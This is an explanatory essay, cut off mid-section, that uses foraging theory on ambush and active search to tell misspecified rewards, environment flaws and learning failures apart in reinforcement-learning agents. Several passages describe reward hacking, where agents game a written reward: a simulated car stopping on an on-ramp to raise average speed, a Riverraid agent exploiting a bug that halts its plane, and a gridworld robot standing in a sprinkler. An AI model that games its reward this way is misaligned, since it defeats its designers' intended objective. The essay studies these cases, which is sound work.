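# Telling a misspecified reward from a strategy that suits the environment in trained agents

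## Two questions about behaviour that looks broken

Reinforcement learning trains programs, such as robot controllers, game players and language models, by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, and a scoring rule returns a number after each action. The training algorithm gradually shifts the agent towards actions that lead to a higher total score. Some trained agents behave in ways that look broken. They stand still, go round in circles, camp in one spot or end the game as soon as it starts. A boat in the video game CoastRunners circled for bonus points instead of racing, and a simulated wolf ran into a boulder instead of hunting sheep.

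Ecologists face a similar puzzle when a predator sits motionless for hours, since it may be ill or it may be hunting. They can use foraging theory, the branch of behavioural ecology that models how animals search for food, to work out when sitting still is a good strategy. The same reasoning can help show whether a trained agent's odd behaviour gets the highest score the scoring rule allows, but it can't show whether that rule matches what its designers wanted.

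### Four reasons to stand still

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a review of scoring rules for self-driving cars, compares three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues presume that people would rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. If so, the car should not set off when the risk of crashing is high enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arriving earns 10 points, crashing loses 990 and staying parked scores 0. If p is the chance of arriving, driving is worth 10p − 990(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.99. Staying parked is therefore a sound strategy for a car that would crash on one trip in fifty. Human drivers reason in much the same way when they stay at home in a storm.

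In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt describe a car that stopped for a different reason, a fault in the reward. They simulated a highway with an on-ramp and deliberately replaced the sensible goal of short commutes with a reward for high average velocity. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars, so average velocity rose, but the average commute grew much longer because the stopped car stayed stuck.

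The same researchers also trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river. They rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. This worked reasonably well, and larger networks generally flew better and also collected more of the game's ordinary points. But some agents exploited a bug that halts the plane at the beginning of the level while the simulator keeps running. They earned reward because a halted plane survives and has nothing to shoot at. This is an environment flaw, a fault in the simulated world that causes unwanted behaviour to be rewarded.

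Mountain Car is a standard test in which a weak car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb the hill on its right. The reward subtracts a little for using the engine and adds a lot for reaching the flag at the top. According to the notes for one version of the task, Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, an agent that doesn't reach the flag early on "will figure out that it is better not to move". Sitting still scores about 0, whereas the task counts as solved above 90. This is a learning failure, because the reward rule and the simulator both work, but training settled on behaviour that scores far below what was possible.

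### The vocabulary, by way of the car in the valley

Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* gives the current specification of Mountain Car. The *state* is everything the agent needs to know about its situation, here the car's position x and its velocity. The *action* is the engine force a, any number from −1 to 1. The transition rule, which turns a state and an action into the next state, adds 0.0015a to the velocity at each step and subtracts 0.0025·cos(3x) for the slope. Gravity therefore outweighs the engine at full force on the steepest ground, so the car cannot drive straight up. The *reward* is −0.1a² at every step, plus 100 on reaching the flag. An episode, or one attempt, ends at the flag or after 999 steps.

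A *policy*, usually written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk according to how late it arrives:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy, J(π), is its average return over all the ways an episode can go, and an *optimal policy* is one with the highest possible J.

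The discount factor γ can determine whether standing still is optimal. Suppose a climb needs 100 steps at full force. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is 90, which is the reward of 100 for reaching the flag minus a fuel penalty of 10. At γ = 0.99 the return falls to about 31, still well above the zero for sitting in the valley. At γ = 0.9 the flag adds less than 0.01 to the return and the fuel penalty is about 1, so staying put is better than climbing. Calling a policy optimal therefore means little without stating γ. This matters in practice because, as Knox and colleagues note, researchers commonly discount future reward to help the algorithm learn, even on tasks whose proper score involves no discounting.

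With γ near 1, the stationary car is plainly a poor policy, and Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, explain how a learner arrives at it. Until the car first reaches the flag, every attempt loses points, and attempts that use the engine less lose fewer. An algorithm that follows this trend turns the engine down towards zero, and with the engine off the car will never earn the 100 points. In their experiments, the widely used algorithm DDPG failed on the task. They then added an earlier stage that tried a wide variety of movements while ignoring the reward, and passed the recorded experience to DDPG. The combination beat the best version of DDPG alone. Since they had changed neither the reward nor the simulator, the improvement is good evidence that learning was the problem. The difference between the best achievable return and an agent's return is its *optimality gap*, which is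 around 90 points for the stationary car.

### When a written reward can come apart from the goal

In all of this the reward was the *written reward*, the function as coded, which training actually increases. Designers also have an *intended objective*, what they wanted the agent to achieve, and often they cannot write it down exactly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how the two can conflict. They treat the intended objective as a second reward function, the true one, and call the written reward a proxy for it. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the true reward and J₂ its value under the proxy. For a given environment and a given set of policies, the pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

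J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the true reward and the proxy rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Switching from one of these policies to the other would then raise the proxy score but lower the true reward, which is what the designers care about.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen under the proxy (1 to 0) but lower under the true reward (1 to 2). This makes the pair of rewards hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, the two rewards never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders, so the omission does no harm.

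Such harmless omissions are rare when the agent can randomise its actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so each reward function defines one direction of improvement in the space of visit counts. If the two directions differ, some small change of policy raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other.

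Nearly every reward function is hackable, so hackability is not much of a diagnosis, and according to the paper it is far from a guarantee of hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a narrower test in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving, and require that the proxy and the true reward correlate over the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. On the highway with the on-ramp, a standard model of human driving scored about −2,280 on the true measure, which penalises commuting time. A policy trained on average speed scored about −57,380, so the stopped car is a very clear case of reward hacking by this test. A policy trained on the true measure, which was possible only because this was a simulation, scored −930.

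### The three parts of a foraging model

Ecologists build their optimality models from much the same pieces. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, lists three kinds of assumption, which he and John Krebs had set out at length in a 1986 book. The *decision* is what the forager controls, the *currency* is what it maximises, and the *constraints* are whatever limits both.

In the prey model, one of the two basic models in the field, a forager meets food items one at a time and either takes or ignores each. The currency, meaning the quantity the forager is assumed to maximise, is its long-term average rate of net energy intake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bird finds a beetle after five seconds of searching on average, spends five more eating it, and gains 10 units of energy, a rate of 1 unit per second. It also finds seeds that yield 4 units but take eight seconds to crack, a rate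 of half a unit per second. Every seed it stops for lowers its average, so the best policy is to ignore seeds however many there are, even though a hungry bird hopping past food would look broken to a casual observer.

| Part of the model | Prey model | Reinforcement learning | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Chance of attacking each type of prey on meeting it | Actions, and the policies that choose among them | Engine force in each state |
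| Currency | Average net energy gained per unit of time | Written reward and discount factor, which together fix the return | −0.1a² per step, 100 at the flag |
| Constraints | Encounter rates, handling times, energy values | States, transition rule, limits on what the agent can sense and do | Slope, engine power, 999 steps |

The comparison between foraging animals and trained agents is imperfect. An ecologist has to guess what quantity an animal is maximizing and test the guess against behaviour, while anyone with access to an agent's code can read its reward, so optimality is easier to judge in the agent, at least in principle. The prey model also assumes that the forager already knows the encounter rates and energy values, which a half-trained agent does not. Finally, the model has no counterpart to an intended objective, because nobody set a goal for the bird.

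We also shouldn't expect much numerical precision from the models. Of 125 studies that Stephens and Krebs tabulated, only 11 showed an unambiguous quantitative fit, although most were not designed to test numerical predictions. Predictions of broad trends, such as a preference for items that yield more energy per second of handling, held up far better. The models are most useful for identifying *environment statistics*, the measurable facts that determine which behaviour works best, such as prey density, travel distance and the energy needed to move.

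### The two questions

Two questions separate the four explanations. Is the policy optimal, or nearly optimal, for the written reward in this environment? Does that reward, in this environment, favour the behaviour the designers intended?

| Optimal for the written reward? | Does the reward favour what was intended? | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sound strategy | Car parked during a storm |
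| Yes | No, though the simulator works as designed | Misspecified reward | Car stopped on the ramp |
| Yes | No, because of a fault in the simulator | Environment flaw | Halted plane in Riverraid |
| No | Yes | Learning failure | Mountain Car with its engine off |

Earlier work drew some of these distinctions. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each of their small test worlds a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. They called a problem one of robustness when the two matched and one of specification when they differed. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases mostly told by the researchers involved, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended limits of their environment.

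The answers to both questions depend on the environment. Suppose the reward is mean velocity, and highway traffic travels at 20 metres per second if the car on the ramp stays stopped, but every car travels at 18 once it merges. With 20 cars on the highway, stopping gives a mean of about 19, so it earns more reward than merging. With five, stopping gives under 17, so merging earns more. The same reward is therefore misspecified in heavy traffic but does no damage in light traffic.

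A policy that earns the most, or nearly the most, under the written reward in the environment as built is *environment-rational*. A policy that scores well on the written reward while failing the intended objective is *gaming*. These are separate properties, and a policy can have both. The stopped car has both, as does a robot in one of the gridworlds that is meant to water tomatoes but whose written reward also gives it points for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent on that reward, its true score was 2.35, compared with 5.86 for their base policy. Knox and colleagues object that terms like "reward hacking" unfairly blame an agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. Here, "gaming" describes a mismatch between two scores and implies no motive.

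Parking is harder to classify than the table makes it look. In a storm, no available policy drives safely enough, so staying parked is the best policy. A half-trained car on a clear day may also be right to stay parked because it drives badly, but a better policy exists, and the car will not find it without driving. Knox and colleagues describe this problem, in which a heavy collision penalty leaves the learner in a "conservative local optimum of not moving".

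Engineers who build walking robots routinely add reward terms to discourage standing still, and these terms can address different faults. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a maze-running robot that loses 0.5 for hitting a wall and gains 0.02 per step for keeping up a forward speed. The designers added the speed bonus so that the robot would not stand still to avoid collisions. Standing still earned nothing under the other terms, while reaching the goal earns 100, enough to offset 200 collisions. Standing still was therefore never the best policy for a robot able to get through the maze, so the bonus guards against a learning failure. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) reports a term added to stop a four-legged robot from staying in place and collecting the maximum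 reward for steady feet and smooth motion. If the weights make those rewards add up to more than walking earns, the original reward was misspecified.

The answer to both questions can also be no, and in such cases better training makes the behaviour worse. The small networks on the highway merged politely, as the designers would have wanted, but only because they had not found the policy their reward favoured. More capable networks found it. Knox and colleagues found that seven of the nine driving rewards they could check this way ranked a trip that ends in a crash above staying parked. A car trained on one of those rewards might still drive normally for a long time.

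## When waiting beats searching: ambush and active search in ecology

Predators find prey in two main ways. In *ambush*, also called sit-and-wait, the predator stays still and lets prey come to it. In *active search*, it moves through the habitat looking for prey. Some species rely almost entirely on one method, while lions, leopards and cheetahs use both. Staying still saves energy and makes the predator harder to notice, but moving lets it cover more ground instead of meeting only the animals that happen to come past. Ecologists have models of this trade-off, which also apply to a simulated agent that collects moving items, as long as the agent's reward includes the same gains and losses as the model.

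### Counting encounters

*Sit-and-wait versus active-search hunting* (Ross and Winterhalder, 2015) provides a convenient model of when human hunters should lie in wait. The model starts from the physics of gases, in which randomly moving molecules collide at a rate that depends on their density and speed. In 1958 J. G. Skellam used this analogy to estimate animal numbers from how many a walking observer sees. Ross and Winterhalder, both anthropologists, instead took the density as known and asked how many animals a hunter should meet.

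Their hunter can see prey within a radius R and hunts for a time T. The prey have density D, the number per unit of area, and move at average speed u. The hunter moves at average speed w, which is zero in ambush.

Suppose first that the hunter stands still and all the prey move in one direction at speed v. The prey that enter the circle during the hunt come from a strip as wide as the circle, 2R, and as long as the distance they travel, vT. The strip has area 2RvT, so on average it holds 2RvTD animals. The direction doesn't matter because a circle has the same width in every direction.

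If the hunter moves too, v becomes the speed of the prey relative to the hunter. An animal walking towards the hunter closes the distance quickly, while one walking alongside may never get nearer. If φ is the angle between their directions, the square of the relative speed is u² + w² − 2uw cos φ. With random directions the last term averages zero, which leaves u² + w². The model therefore takes the average relative speed to be √(w² + u²), and the expected number of encounters is

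E = 2RTD √(w² + u²).

The square-root formula is exact when individual speeds vary like those of gas molecules, but gives a slightly high result when every animal keeps a constant pace. For example, two animals that both walk at 1 km/h in random directions have an average relative speed of about 1.27 km/h, while the formula gives 1.41 km/h.

In an invented example, a hunter who can see 100 metres in every direction spends ten hours in an area with two prey animals per square kilometre, each moving at 3 km/h. A hunter who sits still should meet 12 animals. One who walks at 4 km/h should meet 20, because the effective relative speed of hunter and prey rises from 3 km/h to √(16 + 9) = 5 km/h. If the prey moved at 12 km/h, walking would add only about 5% to the encounters, because the prey's own movement would already produce most of them. If the prey never moved, the sitting hunter would meet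 none.

On this formula, a moving hunter always meets more prey than a sitting one, so ambush can only be better if moving has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Ross and Winterhalder add three. Moving uses more energy. It also frightens animals away, so the density of prey near the hunter, D(w), falls as speed rises. Finally, a fast-moving hunter overlooks some of the animals within range. The share it notices, ξ(w), equals 1 for a hunter at rest.

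### The rule for waiting

Ross and Winterhalder compare the two methods by the energy gained from prey divided by the energy the hunter spends. Let α be the energy in one animal and C(w) the hunter's rate of energy use at speed w. Waiting is better when

2αRT·D(0)ξ(0)·u / C(0) > 2αRT·D(w)ξ(w)·√(w² + u²) / C(w).

The factor 2αRT appears on both sides and cancels. Three ratios are enough to describe the rest:

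| Symbol | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ĉ | C(w)/C(0) | How many times more energy the hunter uses when moving |
| D̂ | D(0)/D(w) | How many times denser the nearby prey are when the hunter sits still |
| ξ̂ | ξ(0)/ξ(w) | How many times better the hunter notices prey when sitting still |

The condition becomes ĈD̂ξ̂·u > √(w² + u²). Squaring both sides and collecting the terms in u gives the rule

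u² > w² / (Ĉ²D̂²ξ̂² − 1).

Waiting beats searching when prey move faster than a threshold speed, which is lower when movement takes more energy or is less effective. Ross and Winterhalder estimated Ĉ using METs, a standard measure of exertion in which sitting at rest is 1. Walking at 5 km/h takes 3.2 METs. If the walker neither frightens nor overlooks any prey, D̂ and ξ̂ are both 1, and the threshold is 5/√(3.2² − 1), or 1.6 km/h. Riding a snowmobile at 88 km/h takes only 2.5 METs, since the rider is mostly sitting, and the threshold is 88/√(2.5² − 1), or 38.4 km/h, an average speed that few animals come near.

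| Way of moving | Speed (km/h) | METs | Threshold prey speed, no losses | Threshold if D̂ξ̂ = 2 | Threshold if D̂ξ̂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Uphill with a 20 kg pack | 6 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Running | 13 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Galloping on horseback | 44 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Snowmobile | 88 | 2.5 | 38.4 | 18 | 7.1 |

Whether a predator should search or wait depends on how much energy searching uses, as well as on how fast the predator is relative to its prey. A predator that runs at 13 km/h does better to sit and wait if its prey average 2 km/h, because running uses almost thirteen times as much energy as sitting. A predator slower than its prey can still do better by searching if searching uses little enough energy.

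The METs measure only the energy that the hunter's own body uses, not the energy in petrol or the horse's feed. The threshold would be much lower if the hunter had to supply the calories for either, so the model's recommendation depends on which energy it includes.

### The answer depends on the currency

Whether waiting beats searching also depends on how the account combines energy gained and energy used. Suppose again that prey move at u = 3 and a hunter can either sit or move at w = 4. Suppose also that sitting uses 1 unit of energy per hour and moving uses 2, and that moving neither frightens prey nor makes the hunter overlook them. Let k be the energy gained per hour for each unit of relative speed, which is 2RDα in the notation above. The hunter gains 3k per hour by sitting and 5k by moving.

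Ross and Winterhalder chose energy gained per unit spent as their currency. By that measure, sitting yields 3k and moving yields 5k/2, or 2.5k, so sitting is better for every value of k. The prey model uses the net rate of energy gain, which is 3k − 1 for sitting and 5k − 2 for moving, so moving is better when k exceeds 0.5.

| k | Gain per unit spent: sit | Gain per unit spent: move | Net rate: sit | Net rate: move |
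|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 48 |

Both currencies can make sense, depending on whether time or energy is scarce. With k = 1, a hunter limited to 100 hours ends with a surplus of 300 units by moving and 200 by sitting. A hunter who can use only 100 units of energy but has unlimited time gains 300 by sitting and 250 by moving.

The choice of currency also decides which facts about the environment matter. Ross and Winterhalder conclude that overall prey density, the energy value of each animal and the hunter's range of vision have no effect on the choice between waiting and searching. That is true only because these quantities cancel in a ratio. Under the net rate, searching wins when

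k(√(w² + u²) − u) > C(w) − C(0),

and all three quantities are inside k. Richer country should then turn a sitting hunter into a moving one.

A reinforcement-learning reward with a step cost, such as Mountain Car's penalty for using the engine, corresponds to the net rate. The agent's return is the points it collects for items minus the points it loses by moving. In an episode of fixed length, this equals the net rate multiplied by the length, so the policy with the highest net rate has the highest return. Discounting doesn't change the ranking of two steady policies like these, because it shrinks both returns in the same proportion. The rule with Ĉ² therefore can't be applied directly to such an agent, but the encounter formula can. With the numbers above and k = 1, an agent that stood still would miss a third of the available return, even though it would be optimal under the ratio rule.

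A sum of step rewards can stand in for the ratio only if the penalty per unit of energy is set to the best ratio available, here 3k. Sitting then scores 3k − 3k, which is zero, and moving scores 5k − 6k, which is negative. But this penalty has to rise whenever the prey become richer, and a penalty written into a program normally stays fixed. Doubling the points per item can therefore turn a stationary agent into a roaming one even though the environment is the same. A flat penalty on every step, whether or not the agent moves, doesn't change which strategy scores higher, because it lowers both totals equally. It matters only if the agent can end the episode early. If k is below one third, even sitting loses energy, and an agent that can end the episode would do best to stop at once.

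### Creeping is worse than either

Ross and Winterhalder also let the hunter choose any speed. They assumed that as the hunter speeds up, its energy use rises steadily and the effective density of prey falls. For slow prey, the best speed is moderately high, and it declines as the prey get faster. When prey speed reaches 3.3 in their example, the hunter does equally well moving at 11.5 or staying still, and for any faster prey it does best staying still. A small change in prey speed can therefore switch the best strategy from moving quickly to not moving at all.

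The jump comes from the square root. Near zero speed, a little movement adds almost nothing to the relative speed, but energy use rises steadily from the start. In the invented case, suppose that k = 1 and that energy use is 1 + w/4, which gives 1 at rest and 2 at the top speed of 4. The net rate is 2 at rest, falls to about 1.93 at a speed of 0.4, returns to 2 at 1.6, and reaches 3 at 4. Standing still is therefore better than searching at any speed below 1.6, but worse than searching faster than that.

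An agent that stays still may have failed to learn rather than found a sound strategy. An algorithm that adjusts the agent's speed in small steps could settle at zero, as with the stationary car in the valley, even though full speed earns 50% more. To show that stillness is environment-rational, we have to compare it with a competent search at full speed. Comparing it with a slightly faster version of the same agent isn't enough.

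### Does a searcher always meet more prey?

The encounter formula assumes random directions, but most real animals keep moving in one direction for a while. In *Efficiency Evaluation of Two Competing Foraging Modes under Different Conditions*, Scharf, Nulman and colleagues (2006) tested whether this difference matters. They simulated a grid of 60 by 60 squares with opposite edges joined, so an animal leaving on one side reappeared on the other. An ambush predator and an active predator both started in the centre, with four prey at the edges, and they recorded how long each predator took to catch prey. Moving carried no penalty. They ran each setting 2,000 times.

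When predator and prey wandered at random, the active predator found prey sooner, as the formula predicts. Its lead shrank and eventually disappeared as their paths became straighter. At equal speeds, the ambush predator even did slightly better. Only a predator faster than its prey gained much from searching, and Scharf and colleagues concluded that predators slower than their prey should ambush.

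Avgar, Horvitz and colleagues (2008), in *How Movement Properties Affect Prey Encounter Rates of Ambush versus Active Predators*, traced the surprising part of this result to the program, which checked for captures only after all the animals had moved. If a predator and its prey stood in neighbouring squares and swapped places, the program counted no encounter. This put only the active predator at a disadvantage, because a predator that never moves can't swap places with its prey. Once Avgar and colleagues also counted encounters that happened during movement, the active predator found prey sooner in every condition. Its lead still narrowed when the prey moved faster or straighter, so even a minor drawback to moving could make ambush the better strategy.

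Scharf, Ovadia and Bouskila (2008), in *Prey Encounter Rate by Predators*, replied that their main trends still held after the correction. They also defended the original rule as a fair description of animals that alternate between moving and pausing to look for prey. Many fish, lizards and birds search this way and can detect prey only during the pauses. In Ross and Winterhalder's terms, such a predator has a high ξ̂.

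Both sides have a point about animals. For simulated agents, it hardly matters which rule is more natural, because the order in which a program moves things and checks for collisions is part of the environment. A predator trained in the original grid and moving at the same speed as its prey would have been right to sit still. An observer who knew only the prey's speed and density could not have told why.

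The number of dimensions could matter too, since fish and birds search a volume instead of an area. In 1977 Gerritsen and Strickler derived a three-dimensional encounter formula for zooplankton, the small animals that drift in open water. They also found that active predators should feed on slow prey and ambush predators on fast prey. In their formula, the average relative speed is u + w²/(3u) when the prey are faster than the predator, and w + u²/(3w) when they are slower.

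Ross and Winterhalder's comparison of the two formulas doesn't support their suggestion that ambush should be more common on land than in water or air. Their three-dimensional threshold, u² > w²/(3(ĈD̂ξ̂ − 1)), holds only for prey faster than the hunter. It exceeds the two-dimensional threshold only when ĈD̂ξ̂ is above 2, and at those values it falls well below the hunter's speed, where the other branch of the formula applies. With the correct branch, a searcher moving at 5 km/h for 3.2 times the resting cost has a threshold of 1.62 km/h in three dimensions and 1.64 km/h in two, so the extra dimension makes hardly any difference under these formulas.

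### Good places to wait

In all of these models, prey are spread evenly, but real hunters rarely choose their hiding places at random. Crocodiles wait in waterholes and pumas near forest trails, and people have built walls and lines of stones to steer animals towards waiting hunters. Ross and Winterhalder warn that knowing where prey will pass can confound their rule. In the formula, if five times as many animals pass a chosen spot as pass an average one, the sitting hunter gains as much as if D̂ were 5, and the threshold for a walker drops from 1.6 to 0.3 km/h. An agent that waits beside a place where items keep arriving may have the same advantage.

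In *Search patterns, resource regeneration, and ambush locations impact the competition*, Scharf (2024) simulated prey that were looking for clumps of food. Active predators caught more prey than ambush predators, but the gap narrowed when the ambush predators waited inside the food patches. When the food grew back, the choice of ambush site mattered more.

Prey that travel in herds affect a hunter differently from prey that gather in good places. If prey come in groups of ten instead of alone, a hunter has a tenth as many encounters but finds ten animals each time, so the average number of animals it meets stays the same. The variance in that number is ten times as large, so luck matters more. According to Ross and Winterhalder, herding shouldn't affect the choice between waiting and searching unless the hunter's movement makes the animals bunch together.

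### Danger, hunger and patches

Higginson and Ruxton (2015), in *Foraging mode switching*, took on several of these complications together. Their forager lives in a long row of locations, most of them empty and some holding a patch of prey. When its own location is empty, it either waits for a patch to appear there or moves along the row. (Models of when to abandon a patch that still holds food, such as the marginal value theorem, deal with a different decision.)

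Let γ be the overall abundance of prey and φ the chance that a patch runs out in any time step, so that the average patch holds 1/φ items. The chance that prey appear at an empty location in the next step is

P(wait) = φ²γ / (1 − φγ).

For a forager that searches at rate a, in a world where patches cluster to a degree ρ, the chance of finding prey is

P(search) = 1 − e^(−a(1 − ρ)φγ).

At Higginson and Ruxton's standard settings (γ = 0.1, φ = 0.25, a = 3, ρ = 0.25), searching finds food in about 5.5% of steps and waiting in about 0.6%, but searching uses four times as much energy and carries four times the risk of being eaten. They worked out the best behaviour under five currencies, some of which don't fully account for this energy use and risk.

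| What the forager maximises | When prey become more abundant | When patches become more clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting prey | Search more* | Search less |
| Net rate of energy gain | Search more | Search less |
| Energy gained per unit of risk from predators | Search less* | Search less |
| Survival, with starvation possible | Search less* | Search more |
| Growth before death, with starvation possible | Search less | Search more |

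*The direction can reverse in some conditions, mostly when patches are very small.

The middle column changes direction because abundant food has two effects. It makes each hour of searching more productive, which favours searching when the main drawback is the energy used. But it also lets a forager get by on waiting, so the forager should wait if searching is dangerous. Higginson and Ruxton therefore expect well-defended animals, such as poisonous insects, to search more in rich habitats and camouflaged animals to search less.

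A forager that can starve should search when its reserves are low and wait when they are high, rather than always doing one or the other. The same applies to a simulated creature that dies when its energy store reaches zero. It may roam at one moment and stay still the next in identical surroundings, which will look erratic to anyone who can't see how much energy it has.

### Prey that learn

Everything so far treats the prey's movement as fixed, but predator and prey can each adjust to the other. *Ambush frequency should increase over time during optimal predator search for prey* (Alpern and colleagues, 2011) models this as a game in which the predator can switch between searching and ambush while the prey decides when to change hiding places. A predator in ambush notices the prey only if the prey moves, so the threat of ambush keeps the prey still, which makes it easy to find by systematic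 search. Neither method is best alone, because the prey would learn to evade constant searching by moving into places already checked, and a predator that always waited would never meet prey that stayed hidden.

The best plan is to mix active search and ambush at random, in proportions that change as the search goes on. Under Alpern and colleagues' square root law, the proportion of active search should equal the square root of the fraction of the area still unexplored. At the start the predator only searches. With a quarter of the area left, it should search half the time and ambush the other half, and ambush becomes more frequent from there. A predator that stays still late in a hunt can therefore be following a good plan even if the prey's speed hasn't changed.

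Computer models can also let predators and prey both adapt by trial and error. *The interaction between ambush predators, search patterns of herbivores, and aggregations* (Scharf, 2021) used a genetic algorithm, which copies and varies the more successful strategies over many generations, to select where predators lay in wait and how directly plant-eaters moved. In a setting like this, the speed and habits of the prey partly result from the predator's own policy, so an observer can't measure them once and treat them as constants in a formula.

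### Lizards, bison and deer

The models broadly agree that mobile prey favour ambush and slow prey favour search. The best-known field evidence comes from desert lizards. In the Kalahari, closely related species all travel at about 0.5 km/h when moving, but some move only 10 to 15% of the time and others 50 to 70%. Huey and Pianka (1981), in *Ecological Consequences of Foraging Mode*, compared lizards in African, Australian and North American deserts. Species that searched widely generally ate more termites and other prey that stay put, while sit-and-wait species ate more active prey. Similarly, sit-and-wait snakes mostly eat lizards that move about, and searching snakes mostly eat lizards that sit.

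Part of this pattern would appear whether or not the lizards had chosen well. A lizard that never searches can eat only what comes past, so its diet will consist of mobile prey even if searching would have fed it better. The diets of the active lizards are more informative, but they are harder to explain than they seem. The encounter formula implies that an active predator should also meet mobile prey more often than sedentary prey, because both animals are moving.

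Scharf (2025), in *Active predators do not necessarily specialize in sedentary prey*, tested this in a simulation with 200 mobile and 200 sedentary prey. When the sedentary prey were scattered at random and everyone moved at the same speed, 58.8% of the active predator's catch was mobile, almost the same as the formula's √2/(√2 + 1), or 58.6%. When the mobile prey moved twice as fast, their share rose to 65.6%. It fell below half mainly when sedentary prey lived in clumps and an ambush predator competed for the mobile ones, and it never fell below 44.5%. So active lizards' preference for termites probably comes partly from clumping, competition or the ease of catching prey that can't run, none of which is in the simple rule. Huey and Pianka found a real association, but it doesn't show that prey speed caused the lizards' way of hunting.

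Experiments in which researchers add prey and watch the predator are a more direct test, but their results conflict. Higginson and Ruxton report that when prey became abundant, some cold-blooded predators switched from searching to ambush and some did the opposite. Others sat still at every density, and one kind went from ambush to searching and back. Their model can accommodate all of these results. For instance, a predator that searched less may have been avoiding danger, or the experimenters may have made the patches smaller when they added prey. Future experiments could usefully measure these factors, but a model this flexible could also be criticized for being able to fit any result.

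Ross and Winterhalder tested their model on changes in technology that altered how much effort it took to move while the prey stayed the same. Before horses reached the Great Plains of North America, people hunted bison on foot with natural traps, and later steered herds along lines of stones towards hidden cliffs. With horses, small groups ranged widely and chased the animals down. Arctic hunters had relied on shooting caribou and other large animals from hiding places, but switched almost at once to searching and chasing after the snowmobile arrived. Hunters of Tibetan antelope made a similar change with motorcycles.

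All three changes go in the predicted direction, but the evidence is qualitative. Nobody counted encounters or measured the energy hunters spent before and after the changes. The new vehicles also let hunters overtake animals once they had found them, which is a separate advantage from finding more, and firearms spread in the same period. The bison drives are an awkward example of sitting and waiting, because people had to move the herds.

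The model explains the switch away from ambush more easily than the earlier habit of ambush. Deer and elk can sprint, but the formula uses their average speed, which is very low. Ross and Winterhalder list 0.16 km/h for elk and 0.13 for mule deer in Oregon, and 0.36 for white-tailed deer in Texas. These speeds are all below the threshold for a hunter on foot, which is 1.6 km/h, or 0.8 uphill with a pack. Without further assumptions, the model therefore predicts that people would have walked in search of these animals long before anyone had a horse or a snowmobile.

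Ambush makes sense only if a moving hunter loses a large share of the animals that a sitting one would have seen. Rearranging the rule gives the size of the loss:

| Prey | Average speed (km/h) | Loss needed: uphill with a pack, 6 km/h | Loss needed: walking, 5 km/h | Loss needed: snowmobile, 88 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elk | 0.162 | 78% | 90% | 99.5% |
| Mule deer | 0.126 | 83% | 92% | 99.6% |
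| White-tailed deer | 0.36 | 52% | 77% | 99.0% |

A hunter on foot could lose this many animals, because they live in open country and are very good at noticing movement. Ross and Winterhalder prefer this explanation. Hiding beside a well-used trail would also favor ambush. For elk, a spot with about five times the usual traffic gives the waiting hunter the same advantage as a 78% loss for a hunter walking uphill. But Ross and Winterhalder had no measurements of how many deer a walking hunter frightens or misses, and the prediction for these animals depends on that number.

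## Artificial life: PolyWorld's cannibals and edge runners

The programmer of a simulated world chooses numbers that a field researcher would have to measure, such as how many deer a walking hunter frightens away. The programmer can also change one of those numbers and run the world again to see whether the behaviour changes. Artificial life is the field that studies populations of computer creatures that reproduce, mutate and compete. In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Yaeger (1994) described PolyWorld, a simulator of this kind that he had written at Apple Computer. Several of its populations settled into behaviour that looked broken, and in one case he altered the world to find out why.

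### How PolyWorld works

PolyWorld is a flat plain on which pieces of food grow at random. Each organism sees the world from where it stands as a strip of coloured pixels. The pixels, the organism's energy level and a random number are the inputs to a small neural network. The network's seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving forward, turning, widening or narrowing the organism's view, and brightening the front of its body.

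Everything an organism does uses energy, including running its network. The energy it spends in one time step is

strength × (Σ aᵢkᵢ + network cost + fixed drain),

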